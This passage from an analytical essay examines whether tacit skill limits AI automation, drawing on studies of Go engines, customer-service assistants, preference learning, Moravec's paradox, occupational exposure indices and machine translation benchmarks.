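The 37th move of the second game became famous. Susskind says it broke a traditional rule against placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describes a narrower convention in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Players learn to use a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's, only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. A system that had only copied human players probably wouldn't have chosen that move.

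A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver recalls that over 40 days of playing itself, it discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. This complicates Susskind's contrast, because it shows that a machine can play like a person without having learnt from one. AlphaGo Zero presumably arrived at human rules because they were good, and then went beyond them.

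People have since learnt from these machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that Go players' decisions became better and more original after such systems appeared. The improvement remained when the researchers left out every move that matched the AI's choice, so the players were not just memorising its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess ideas from the related system AlphaZero, and four top grandmasters became better at solving positions that used them.

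Susskind's medical example is weaker. Researchers at Stanford trained a system on 129,450 past cases, and it could identify skin cancer from pictures as accurately as dermatologists. Susskind writes that there is no reason to think its rules must resemble a doctor's, which is true but doesn't show that they differ. Better evidence comes from a commercially approved melanoma detector that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described in Communications of the ACM in 2021. Surgical ink on the skin next to harmless moles easily misled it, probably because doctors tend to mark the moles they already suspect, so ink and cancer often appeared together in the training pictures. A dermatologist would not make this mistake, so the detector's rules did differ from a doctor's, and in this respect they were worse.

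Good evidence also supports the explanation Susskind rejected. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o, a language model, 320 short conversations in which a child made a mistake in maths, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to write down how the experts decided what to say. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step framework from their answers. People who had never tutored maths then read the model's guidance, the experts' framework or nothing, and replied to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, those who read nothing scored 0.84 below the experts. The experts' framework cut the gap to 0.43, and the model's guidance closed it.

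GPT-4o also scored the replies, and the model's guidance had a clear advantage over the experts' framework in how caring the replies were, but not in how useful they were. The experts' framework, drawn from interviews, listed encouraging and motivating the child only among ten options under a broader step, while the model's guidance made acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement separate steps. The experts had therefore put this advice into words but given it less prominence. The experiment shows that a model can draw better guidance from a record of behaviour than experts gave in interviews, but the clearest improvement was in something fairly easy to state.

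Cheng argues that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture. He reasons that a complete set of such rules would amount to an expert system, and that expert systems have proved much weaker than language models. But the expert systems that failed contained only the rules their builders had managed to collect, so a better set might still exist.

### Susskind's list of failed predictions

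Susskind supports his charge with five tasks that economists had said could not readily be automated: driving, legal writing, medical diagnosis, waiting at tables and naming a bird from a glimpse. He says machines were soon doing each of them. The economists had mostly been describing the technology of the day, so some of these count as failed predictions only if they also meant that automation would not come soon. The examples also differ a good deal in what the machine did.

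The restaurant example is the weakest. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn wrote that taking orders and waiting at tables were hard to automate, and later that year the chains Chili's and Applebee's announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. This was environmental control, because the restaurants changed the setting so that customers did part of the waiter's job. The tablets did not learn to notice that a table was in a hurry or to talk a hesitant customer through the menu. They still reduce the need for waiters, which counts against a forecast about employment, but they are little evidence of whether machines can acquire a waiter's skill.

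Susskind writes that "a type of driverless car" appeared two years after the 2003 paper. He concedes in a footnote that these early cars had a low level of autonomy, and thanks Frank Levy, who co-wrote the paper, for pointing this out. A car that drives itself only in limited conditions is a poor counter-example to a claim about what truck drivers do.

For legal writing, he cites the document automation systems that were common in large law firms by 2018. These systems mostly filled in templates based on a lawyer's answers, so they followed written rules, as the 2003 model would have predicted. Language models that draft legal documents are a much better counterexample, but they came later.

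The remaining two involve learning from examples, though each machine did only part of the task on the list. The Stanford system classified a picture, which is one step in a diagnosis. The bird app, Merlin, identifies birds from photographs, so a person must first spot and photograph the bird. Even so, nobody can fully explain how they recognise a bird or a suspicious mole, and machines learnt to do both from labelled pictures.

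Susskind was right that economists expected too little of machines, and later systems have strengthened his case. But the theory he offers in place of theirs does not help much in predicting what machines will do next. He proposes that machines will take over tasks that are "routinisable", meaning that somebody can compose a routine that lets a machine do them, whether or not people work that way. The surest way to find out whether a task is routinisable is to try to build the machine. Susskind says the set of routinisable tasks changes over time, but he gives no way to tell which tasks will join it next.

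### Passing on the habits of the best workers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, tested whether a model could pick up unspoken skill at a large American software company, where support staff answer small businesses' technical questions by online chat. Another firm had built an assistant on an OpenAI language model and trained it on records of past chats. The records showed whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company regarded that agent as a top performer. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

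The data covered 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. Because training places and money were limited, the company gave agents the assistant at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The economists could therefore compare changes in the work of agents who had just received it with changes among colleagues who had not. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent, from about two. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth did not become more productive, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

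We would expect this pattern if the model had learnt how the best agents work and was passing it on. Two other results support this explanation. On a scale where 1 means that two texts are identical in meaning, the similarity between the messages of strong and weak agents rose from 0.55 without the assistant to 0.61 with it. The economists call this only suggestive, because customers may also have changed what they asked about. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they received it. This gain was clear among agents who had followed its suggestions closely but absent among those who had often ignored them, so the agents seem to have learnt from the assistant without anyone having written a lesson.

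Some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with tacit skill. The assistant also gave agents links to the company's technical documents, which are codified knowledge. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and served American customers, and the assistant made their English more fluent. The study does not measure how much of the 15 per cent came from each source.

An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer-service agents, found a similar pattern but more harm to the best agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, especially for weaker agents. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, so the assistant improved their experience without solving more of their problems. The best fifth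 of agents received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. These agents used it less than others did, so blind trust in it is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted the way they juggled several chats at once.

Both assistants gave weaker workers some of the abilities that stronger ones already had. Neither study had the assistant handle customers alone, so the results don't show whether either assistant had learnt enough to replace average agents, let alone the best.

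### Learning what people like

A good baker also has to judge which loaves are fit to sell, and Collins regards this as the part of the skill that belongs to a community. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues measured how much of a similar kind of judgement a model can learn from past verdicts. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Their 42 tasks included predicting which stories readers would vote for and which papers a conference would accept.

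The researchers compared three kinds of model. The first used only programs that check a text, for example by testing whether software runs. The second added written criteria, such as whether a story can be read aloud without stumbling, and a language model scored each text against them. The third also learnt directly from the texts and the verdicts on them. If the third model predicts the verdicts better than the second, it has learnt something from the examples that the criteria leave out.

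The score for each model is the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The share of learnable preference that written criteria and programs can capture is then

share = (*A* − 0.5) / (*F* − 0.5)

where *A* is the score with criteria and programs and *F* is the score of the full model. For votes on short stories on Reddit, *A* was 0.665 and *F* was 0.792, so the share was 0.165 divided by 0.292, or about 57 per cent. The other 43 per cent of what the full model could predict came only from learning directly from examples.

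Written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the learnable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Surprisingly, they captured about 85 per cent of what the full model could predict about Reddit votes on jokes. Learning from examples added nothing for experts' lists of the best stories, and helped most with citations of academic papers. When the full model and the criteria-based model disagreed about which paper had done better, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

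The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This fits Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge, but it also suggests that a model can learn some of that knowledge from a community's recorded choices. The full model still ranked the less popular story first about one time in five. Some of those errors must come from luck and personal taste, and the study does not show how many come from shared judgement that the model failed to learn.

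Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have proved that tacit knowledge explains the gap. They ruled out several other explanations, such as too few criteria or a poor judge, but no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an expert's criteria might have narrowed the gap. The gap may also understate the role of tacit skill. One criterion was whether a sentence stumbles when read aloud. Judging that takes an ear for rhythm, and the language model that applied the criterion learned whatever ear it has from examples, so some unwritten skill contributed to the part of the score credited to written criteria.

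### Learning what people could have stated

Kambhampati accepts that learning from examples was the right approach to recognising faces and speech, where nobody could supply the rules, but he worries that engineers now use it even where people could supply them. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's written procedures and insists on working them out by watching colleagues. The employee might notice habits that the procedures leave out, but would be very inefficient. He cites researchers who had a system learn to solve a Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the rules are simple and well known. He has also heard of companies turning their written procedures into training data so that a model can learn the procedures from it.

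In his view this is dangerous as well as wasteful, because a doctor who shares no concepts with a diagnostic system cannot easily question its answer or correct it. His example is the melanoma detector that was misled by surgeon's ink. A person can state the rule "ignore marks made by the surgeon" in one sentence, but a system that learns only from pictures needs enough pictures of marked, harmless moles to discover it.

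This is an objection to how engineers build systems, not a prediction that the systems will fail, and it has weakened somewhat since 2021. People can now give a language model a company manual in plain words, and it will follow much of it. The model learnt to read the manual from examples, and nobody has to turn the procedures back into data. But it may still misapply an instruction, and its users still cannot inspect the rules it learnt in training. Kambhampati's lesson for forecasters is that a high score on test cases is weaker evidence of skill when those cases share accidents of the training data, such as the ink marks.

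## The case that data, bodies and feedback matter more than tacitness

According to a third view, most of the difficulty that people attribute to tacit skill comes from a lack of data, feedback or a suitable body. A system that learns from examples needs records of the task, and hardly anyone has recorded what a baker's hands do. Tacit tasks have often resisted automation because such records are scarce, because nobody can easily score an attempt, or because a machine cannot practise without doing damage. Many also require a body that can feel and grip. If this view is right, whether workers can explain what they do matters little in itself.

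A made-up example shows how tacitness could seem important when it isn't. Suppose 40 of 50 tacit tasks are poorly recorded, compared with 10 of 50 explicit tasks. Suppose also that 90 per cent of poorly recorded tasks resist automation for ten years, compared with 20 per cent of well-recorded ones, whether or not they are tacit. Then 38 of the tacit tasks resist (36 + 2), but only 17 of the explicit ones (9 + 8). Tacitness would appear to more than double the chance of resistance, even though it adds no predictive information once we know which tasks are well recorded.

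Tacitness may still be one cause of the shortage. People who cannot describe a skill write fewer manuals about it and find it harder to write down a test of success. But a camera or sensor can end a shortage of records without making the skill any easier to describe.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that much of what people find easy, such as grasping and walking, is hard for machines, and vice versa. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that by 1965 computers could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers connected computers to cameras and robot arms, and were shocked by the results. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

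Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They don't notice this because, until recently, they had nothing better to compare themselves with. He estimated that the computers of 1991 were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

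Many of the skills that Moravec's paradox marks as hard for machines are also tacit, including riding a bicycle and recognising a face. But tacitness and Moravec's explanation lead to different predictions about skills that are tacit but recent in evolutionary terms. For example, a mathematician may be unable to explain a hunch about which proof will work. If tacit skills are hard to automate, machines will struggle to match such hunches, whereas Moravec's explanation implies that they will match them fairly early.

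Moravec was predicting the order in which machines would gain skills, not a permanent limit on them. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected machines to do simple household chores by 2010 and to have human intellectual abilities by 2040. He also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skill once computers had enough power to match the whole brain.

### Erdil's version

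Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, thought the age of a skill was not enough. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Erdil added that a skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it.

Erdil began by arguing that the human genome is too small to specify the strength of every connection in the brain. It has only about 3 billion base pairs, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's general design and its way of learning, and each person learns the rest. Erdil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which adds up to 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of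 30.

Leading AI systems already used at least that much computing in training, and far more data than a person encounters. Since they still did worse than people at many tasks, Erdil concluded that the brain must have better ways of learning them. He expected its advantage to be greatest in perception and movement, where natural selection had acted longest and most strongly. AI should master a task early if the brain has little such advantage in it and if AI can train on much more data than a person could take in during a lifetime.

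Erdil also offered a rough way to spot such tasks. Strong selection leaves people with similar abilities, and they then think of the skill as easy because they judge difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else. So the wider the gap between typical and outstanding people with the same training, the earlier he expected a task to be automated.

In December 2024 he listed four kinds of work that he expected AI to automate early, at least in part:

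- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science
- software engineering
- art that doesn't depend on hand skills, such as novels, music and digital pictures
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely

He thought people would keep the management posts themselves for social and legal reasons. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer because their work needs dexterity. He left teachers and pharmacists out of this group, since work can be done in person without needing dexterity.

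This list is useful because it contradicts the advice that follows from claims about tacit skill, which is that a senior scientist's judgement is among the skills safest from automation. In a later essay, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil criticised a well-known study for treating scientific skill as a sign that a task would resist language models. He thought it was a reason to expect automation. His list gives the order in which tasks will be automated but no dates, so it would be refuted if robots could repair cars before AI could do research, but not if progress were slow on everything.

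### Was the paradox ever tested?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead focus on the tasks that interest them and ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and others that seem hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving these out makes it look as though tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa, even if there is no such pattern.

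Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. Recognising objects is an old and valuable skill, and people used to cite it as an illustration of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, performance rose dramatically when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. Anyone predicting from evolutionary age in 2010 would have expected vision to stay hard. Erdil's version of the paradox can account for this, because he allows plentiful data to make up for worse learning methods. That makes it more plausible than Moravec's version, but also harder to refute.

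Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a single skill that is easy for machines. He suggests that AI became so good at chess because it could get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of moves. It can't get such feedback on millions of legal arguments. If he is right, the kind of feedback available is a better predictor of what AI can do than the age of the skill.

### Keeping score

A system that learns by practising needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says older software easily automates "what you can specify" and newer software "what you can verify". He uses this to explain why AI has progressed faster in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, than in creative and strategic work.

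In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He gives no units or dates, so his "law" can help to rank tasks but not to predict when AI will do them.

Practice also has to be safe and easy to repeat. AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing itself because each game ended with an undisputed winner and losing had almost no consequences. A machine learning to make sourdough by trial and error would have to wait hours for each loaf and then find somebody to taste it. A machine learning surgery that way would injure patients. Simulation can help, and in 1991 Moravec imagined a kitchen robot that would rehearse making beef Stroganoff in software until it stopped banging its elbow.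 But he warned that its builders would have to supply a vast amount of knowledge about how kitchens and their contents behave.

A score that is easy to produce does not always need a written rule. Spangher and colleagues found that a model could learn part of readers' taste in stories from their votes, and another system could train on that model's scores. The scores would sometimes be wrong, though, and training would then reinforce the mistakes.

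### Data as a by-product of work

How well people have recorded a task can change. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which work produces data as a by-product. The data, which may contain tacit know-how, makes machines more productive, and firms then use them for more of the work. Firms give a task to machines when

*m* / *r* > *h* / *w*

where *m* is how much a machine produces in an hour and *r* is what that hour costs, while *h* and *w* are the same quantities for a worker. More data raises *m*. Suppose a baker makes 20 loaves an hour for £12, or about 1.7 loaves per pound. A machine that makes 3 loaves an hour for £2 produces only 1.5 per pound, so the baker keeps the work. If more data raises its output to 4 loaves, it produces 2 per pound and takes over. The machine could make bread all along, so only deployment changed.

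In this model, which is theoretical rather than empirical, automation can begin quickly but eventually slows down, leaving people with a long tail of tasks that machines could do, but at greater cost. An observer might easily mistake those remaining tasks for proof that only people can do them.

Some firms now deliberately generate data to train AI. Meta has begun capturing employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots to train AI to do office work (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, 2026). Start-ups are building imitation workplaces, with an email inbox and a web browser, where AI can practise. Office work is much easier to record than plumbing because so much of it is already done on a computer.

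### Schaal's index

One answer to Narayanan's complaint about selection is to rate a long list of tasks that AI researchers did not choose. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used more than 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Three language models, OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each task 0, 1 or 2 on four factors. On every factor, 2 meant most automatable. The instructions to the models included these examples:

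| Factor | What earns a 2 | Example of a 0 | Example of a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance variance (*PV*) | Trained workers differ widely in their results | Taking routine blood samples | Devising trading strategies |
| Tacit knowledge (*TK*) | Beginners can do it with little training | Inspecting a venue for an event | Typing data from paper forms |
| Data abundance (*DA*) | Many digital examples exist | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
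| Algorithmic gap (*AG*) | The human brain has little advantage | Repairing household plumbing | Writing software documentation |

The first factor is Erdil's proxy for evolution, and the last covers physical handling, social understanding and common sense. The exposure of an occupation, *E*, is a weighted average over its tasks:

*E* = Σ *w* × ¼(*PV* + *TK* + *DA* + *AG*) / Σ *w*

The weight *w* is 2 for tasks that O\*NET counts as core to the occupation and 1 for the rest. For example, an occupation might have two tasks. The core task is expert desk work that scores 2 on every factor except tacit knowledge, where it scores 0, so its average is 1.5. The minor task is simple manual work that scores 2 for tacit knowledge and 0 for everything else, so its average is 0.5. The occupation's exposure is (2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5) / 3, or about 1.17 out of 2.

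The most exposed occupations were online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians. The least exposed were riggers, power-line installers and repairers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of furnace linings, and oil and gas labourers. Among broad categories, management, science and technical work ranked highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked lowest. Schaal suspects that the high score for pharmacy technicians is an error, because the three models disagreed about them more than about any other occupation. Gemini gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its name.

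The tacit-knowledge scores tended to move in the opposite direction from the other three. They were also the only scores that fell as wages rose. A high score means little tacit knowledge, so better-paid work needed more of it. Schaal connects this with the studies in which AI seemed to hurt junior workers more than senior ones. But the factor measures something closer to expertise, because the instructions told the models to judge tacit knowledge largely by training, education and seniority, all of which employers pay more for. The same instructions would lead a model to rate recognising a face, a standard example of tacit knowledge, as needing hardly any, because a beginner can do it.

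The index also cannot show whether tacit knowledge protects a job from automation, because its formula assumes this by giving lower scores to tasks that need more tacit knowledge. For much well-paid desk work, that factor lowers the score while the other three raise it, and the split is not visible in the average.

Schaal counts the index's close match with Erdil's list as support for the theory. This is weak evidence, because the models were instructed to apply Erdil's ideas. Some of the examples they were given also resembled the findings. Debugging and software documentation both illustrated a score of 2, and technical work ranked near the top of the index. Schaal acknowledges that the examples may have influenced the ratings, and that Gemini successfully rated only about 60 per cent of the tasks.

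### Agreement between indices

Schaal's main check was to compare the new index with the best-known index of exposure to language models, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. As *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains, people and a language model produced the 2023 ratings by judging whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task took without lowering the quality. The two indices correlate at 0.72, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Schaal's index correlates negatively with three indices from before the chatbot era, including Frey and Osborne's estimates. Schaal thinks the negative correlations reflect a change in what machines can automate, but they could also mean that one generation of indices is wrong.

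Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index agreed with the Eloundou study mainly because both rated physical jobs, such as dishwashing and stonemasonry, as not exposed to AI. The index measures how easily AI could learn a task by practising in software. Language models rated 17,951 tasks on eight qualities, such as whether someone can verify the result and whether a computer can simulate the setting. Physical tasks automatically scored zero. Across all tasks, the index had a correlation of 0.912 with the language model's ratings in the Eloundou study. When the researchers removed the physical tasks, that correlation fell to 0.379, and the correlation with the human ratings was −0.102. Schaal did not report a similar check, and all five of the least exposed occupations in Schaal's index are physical.

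The indices often disagree about desk work, where forecasters most need help. Power plant operators score high for learning by practice because instruments give them immediate feedback, but low for exposure to language models because they handle little text. Chief executives and musicians score low on the first measure and high on the second.

The choice of model can also affect the scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou instructions to three newer models, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes their objection that the method is "circular", because the technology under study is used to measure its own reach. Scores from Schaal's two stronger models correlated at 0.81. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found correlations of about 0.97 between their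 main model and each of two others. Such agreement makes random error less likely, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about plumbing.

Only what happens can show whether an exposure index is right, and the research organisation Equitable Growth says that researchers cannot yet compare exposure predictions with evidence. Schaal cites one partial check, in which records of how people used Microsoft's Copilot correlated with the Eloundou scores at more than 0.7. These records show what people use Copilot for, which may include tasks it cannot do alone. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that one measure of AI use is partly made up of theoretical exposure scores, so it cannot independently confirm them. Falling employment in exposed jobs is also weak evidence that the predictions were right, because *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the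 decline to before the technology that is supposed to have caused it.

### Where the three views disagree

Tasks fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are tacit and how well people have recorded them. The table shows when machines will become capable of each kind, according to the bold form of each view.

| Kind of task | Example | Tacit skill is a lasting barrier | Machines learn tacit skill from examples | Data, bodies and feedback decide |
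|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, richly recorded | Running a payroll | Early | Early | Early |
| Explicit, poorly recorded | Working out a rare type of pension from written rules | Early | Early, using the rules | Early, because the rules also provide a check |
| Tacit, richly recorded | Spotting skin cancer in photographs | Late or never | Early | Early if attempts are cheap to score and practice is safe, otherwise later |
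| Tacit, poorly recorded | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Late or never | Late, until somebody records it | Late, and records may not be enough without good sensors and safe practice |

Tacit tasks with poor records are a bad test, because all three views imply that they will be hard. A machinist who predicts in 2026 that no machine will adjust a worn lathe by feel before 2030 may well be right, but that wouldn't show that tacitness was the reason. Explicit tasks are also poor tests unless they need hands. Even then, if a machine understood every word of a boiler manual but could not fit the part, the obstacle might be its body or the unwritten skill of using tools.

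The views lead to different predictions about tacit tasks with rich records. If machines master these tasks, tacitness alone is not a lasting barrier. Comparing tasks within this group would then help decide between the other two views. If rich records are enough, machines should do about equally well whether or not attempts are easy to score, but if feedback matters as much as the third view implies, they should do much better where scoring is easy.

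Forecasters would have to sort the tasks before seeing the results, because once a machine has learnt a skill, they could easily decide that the skill was never tacit or that the records must have been good enough. The third view is especially easy to defend after the fact because it includes so many possible obstacles. A cleaner test would follow a single tacit task as its records grew from scarce to plentiful, while the people who did it remained just as unable to explain how. If the barrier view is right, the extra records would make little difference.

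## Can translation skill be learned from finished texts?

Translation comes close to testing whether a tacit skill can be learned from finished work. Translators cannot give a full set of rules for what they do, but they leave many published translations that can be compared with the originals. These texts don't show which words a translator tried and rejected, or why. Over the past few decades, computers have gained access to far more of them, while translators have become no better at explaining their work.

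### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1950s and came to doubt the field's main goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he argued that a machine working alone would not match a qualified translator in the foreseeable future. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

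Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the early research, had suggested that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers, who know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, even though the story does not mention their sizes. A machine would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he thought the idea absurd because people know endlessly many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.

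This knowledge is tacit in a different way from a cyclist's balance. Anyone can say that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen, but nobody can list in advance every such fact a translator will need. So a machine might be able to learn these facts from texts whose authors took them for granted.

Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occurred, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. As long as some articles did, he argued, a person would have to correct the machine's output, so researchers should plan for people and machines to work together. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) made the stronger claim that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific and technical texts.

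An American government committee, ALPAC, reached a similar view of the technology of the day. The head of the National Science Foundation had asked for the review in 1964. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, found that machines were slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translators, and concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended aids for human translators, such as automatic dictionaries. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Unlike Bar-Hillel's "never", its conclusion was limited to what anyone could foresee in 1966. It also rested partly on cost, which matters for deployment but not for capability.

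### From dictionaries to language models

Rule-based systems looked up words in a dictionary and applied grammar rules written by linguists. To translate Bar-Hillel's sentence, a programmer could add a rule that a pen with something large inside it is an enclosure. But the program would need the size of every object in the dictionary, and more rules for exceptions such as doll's houses and fairy tales. Bar-Hillel dismissed such fixes because they would fail on the next example, and he was largely right about these systems.

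From about 1990, researchers at IBM replaced the hand-written rules with counts from existing translations, such as the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. To translate an English sentence *E*, a statistical system looked for the French sentence *F* with the highest value of

*P*(*F*) × *P*(*E* | *F*)

The first term is the probability of *F* as a piece of French, and the second is the probability of *E* as its English translation. In practice these systems relied on words and short phrases. Suppose their records contain "in the pen" 40 times, and the translator chose the French for a writing pen 30 times and the French for a playpen 10 times. These counts favour the writing pen by three to one, whatever object the sentence says is in the pen.

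Nearby words can help, but Bar-Hillel had already described how they can mislead. A program that links "inkstand" with writing will translate "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrongly in "The inkstand was in the pen". His main survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, also includes a section on the overestimation of statistics. Statistical systems removed the need for hand-written rules, but they still had little access to the facts needed to translate his example correctly.

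Neural systems, which took over in the mid-2010s, represent each word as a list of numbers and adjust those numbers according to the other words in the sentence and their order. In 2017 Google researchers tested their new design, the transformer, on the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" and on the same sentence with "wide" in place of "tired". "It" refers to the animal in the first sentence and the street in the second, so French needs a masculine pronoun in the first and a feminine one in the second. Unlike the system Google Translate was then using, the transformer chose correctly both times, although nobody had told it that animals get tired or that streets can be wide.

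Language models went further by training on ordinary writing as well as translations, and by processing the whole story at once. They now correctly interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence about Little John's box as a playpen. That sentence has become a poor test because it is famous enough for discussions of it to be in their training data, but the models also handle new sentences of the same kind. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong to assume that somebody would have to supply it fact by fact.

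### The parity dispute of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on a standard set of news articles from the previous year. Bilingual raters scored the translations one sentence at a time against the Chinese. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and the professionals', and their system met that standard. It also scored higher than non-professional translators.

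In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk gave professional translators the same set of machine and human translations. Some raters compared single sentences and others whole articles. They judged how well a translation conveyed the Chinese (adequacy) and, separately, how fluent the English was.

| What the raters compared | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
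|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Each row is based on about 200 judgements. For adequacy, the machine's lead on single sentences was too small to rule out chance, but the human lead on whole articles was statistically significant. A machine that translates each sentence separately may give one company two different names, and a rater who sees only one of the sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

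*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) pointed out another flaw in the test articles. Half of the Chinese text had been translated from English, and such text tends to be easier to translate back. Human translators did better than the machine on articles first written in Chinese. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) therefore advised researchers to use original texts, whole documents and professional raters.

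Critics changed the standard after a machine had met it, but they had good reason, because people read articles rather than isolated sentences. They also accepted some later claims. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined claims about three directions of translation at a 2019 competition and accepted only the claim that machines had matched human translators from English into German.

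### Machines and translators in 2025 and 2026

That competition is part of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has since adopted much of the critics' advice. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested systems on recent texts originally written in the source language, choosing difficult ones where they had enough to choose from. For most languages, raters saw each passage in the context of its document, marked the translation errors and scored it from 0 to 100. The table shows some results for translation from English.

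| Into | Best system | Human translator |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

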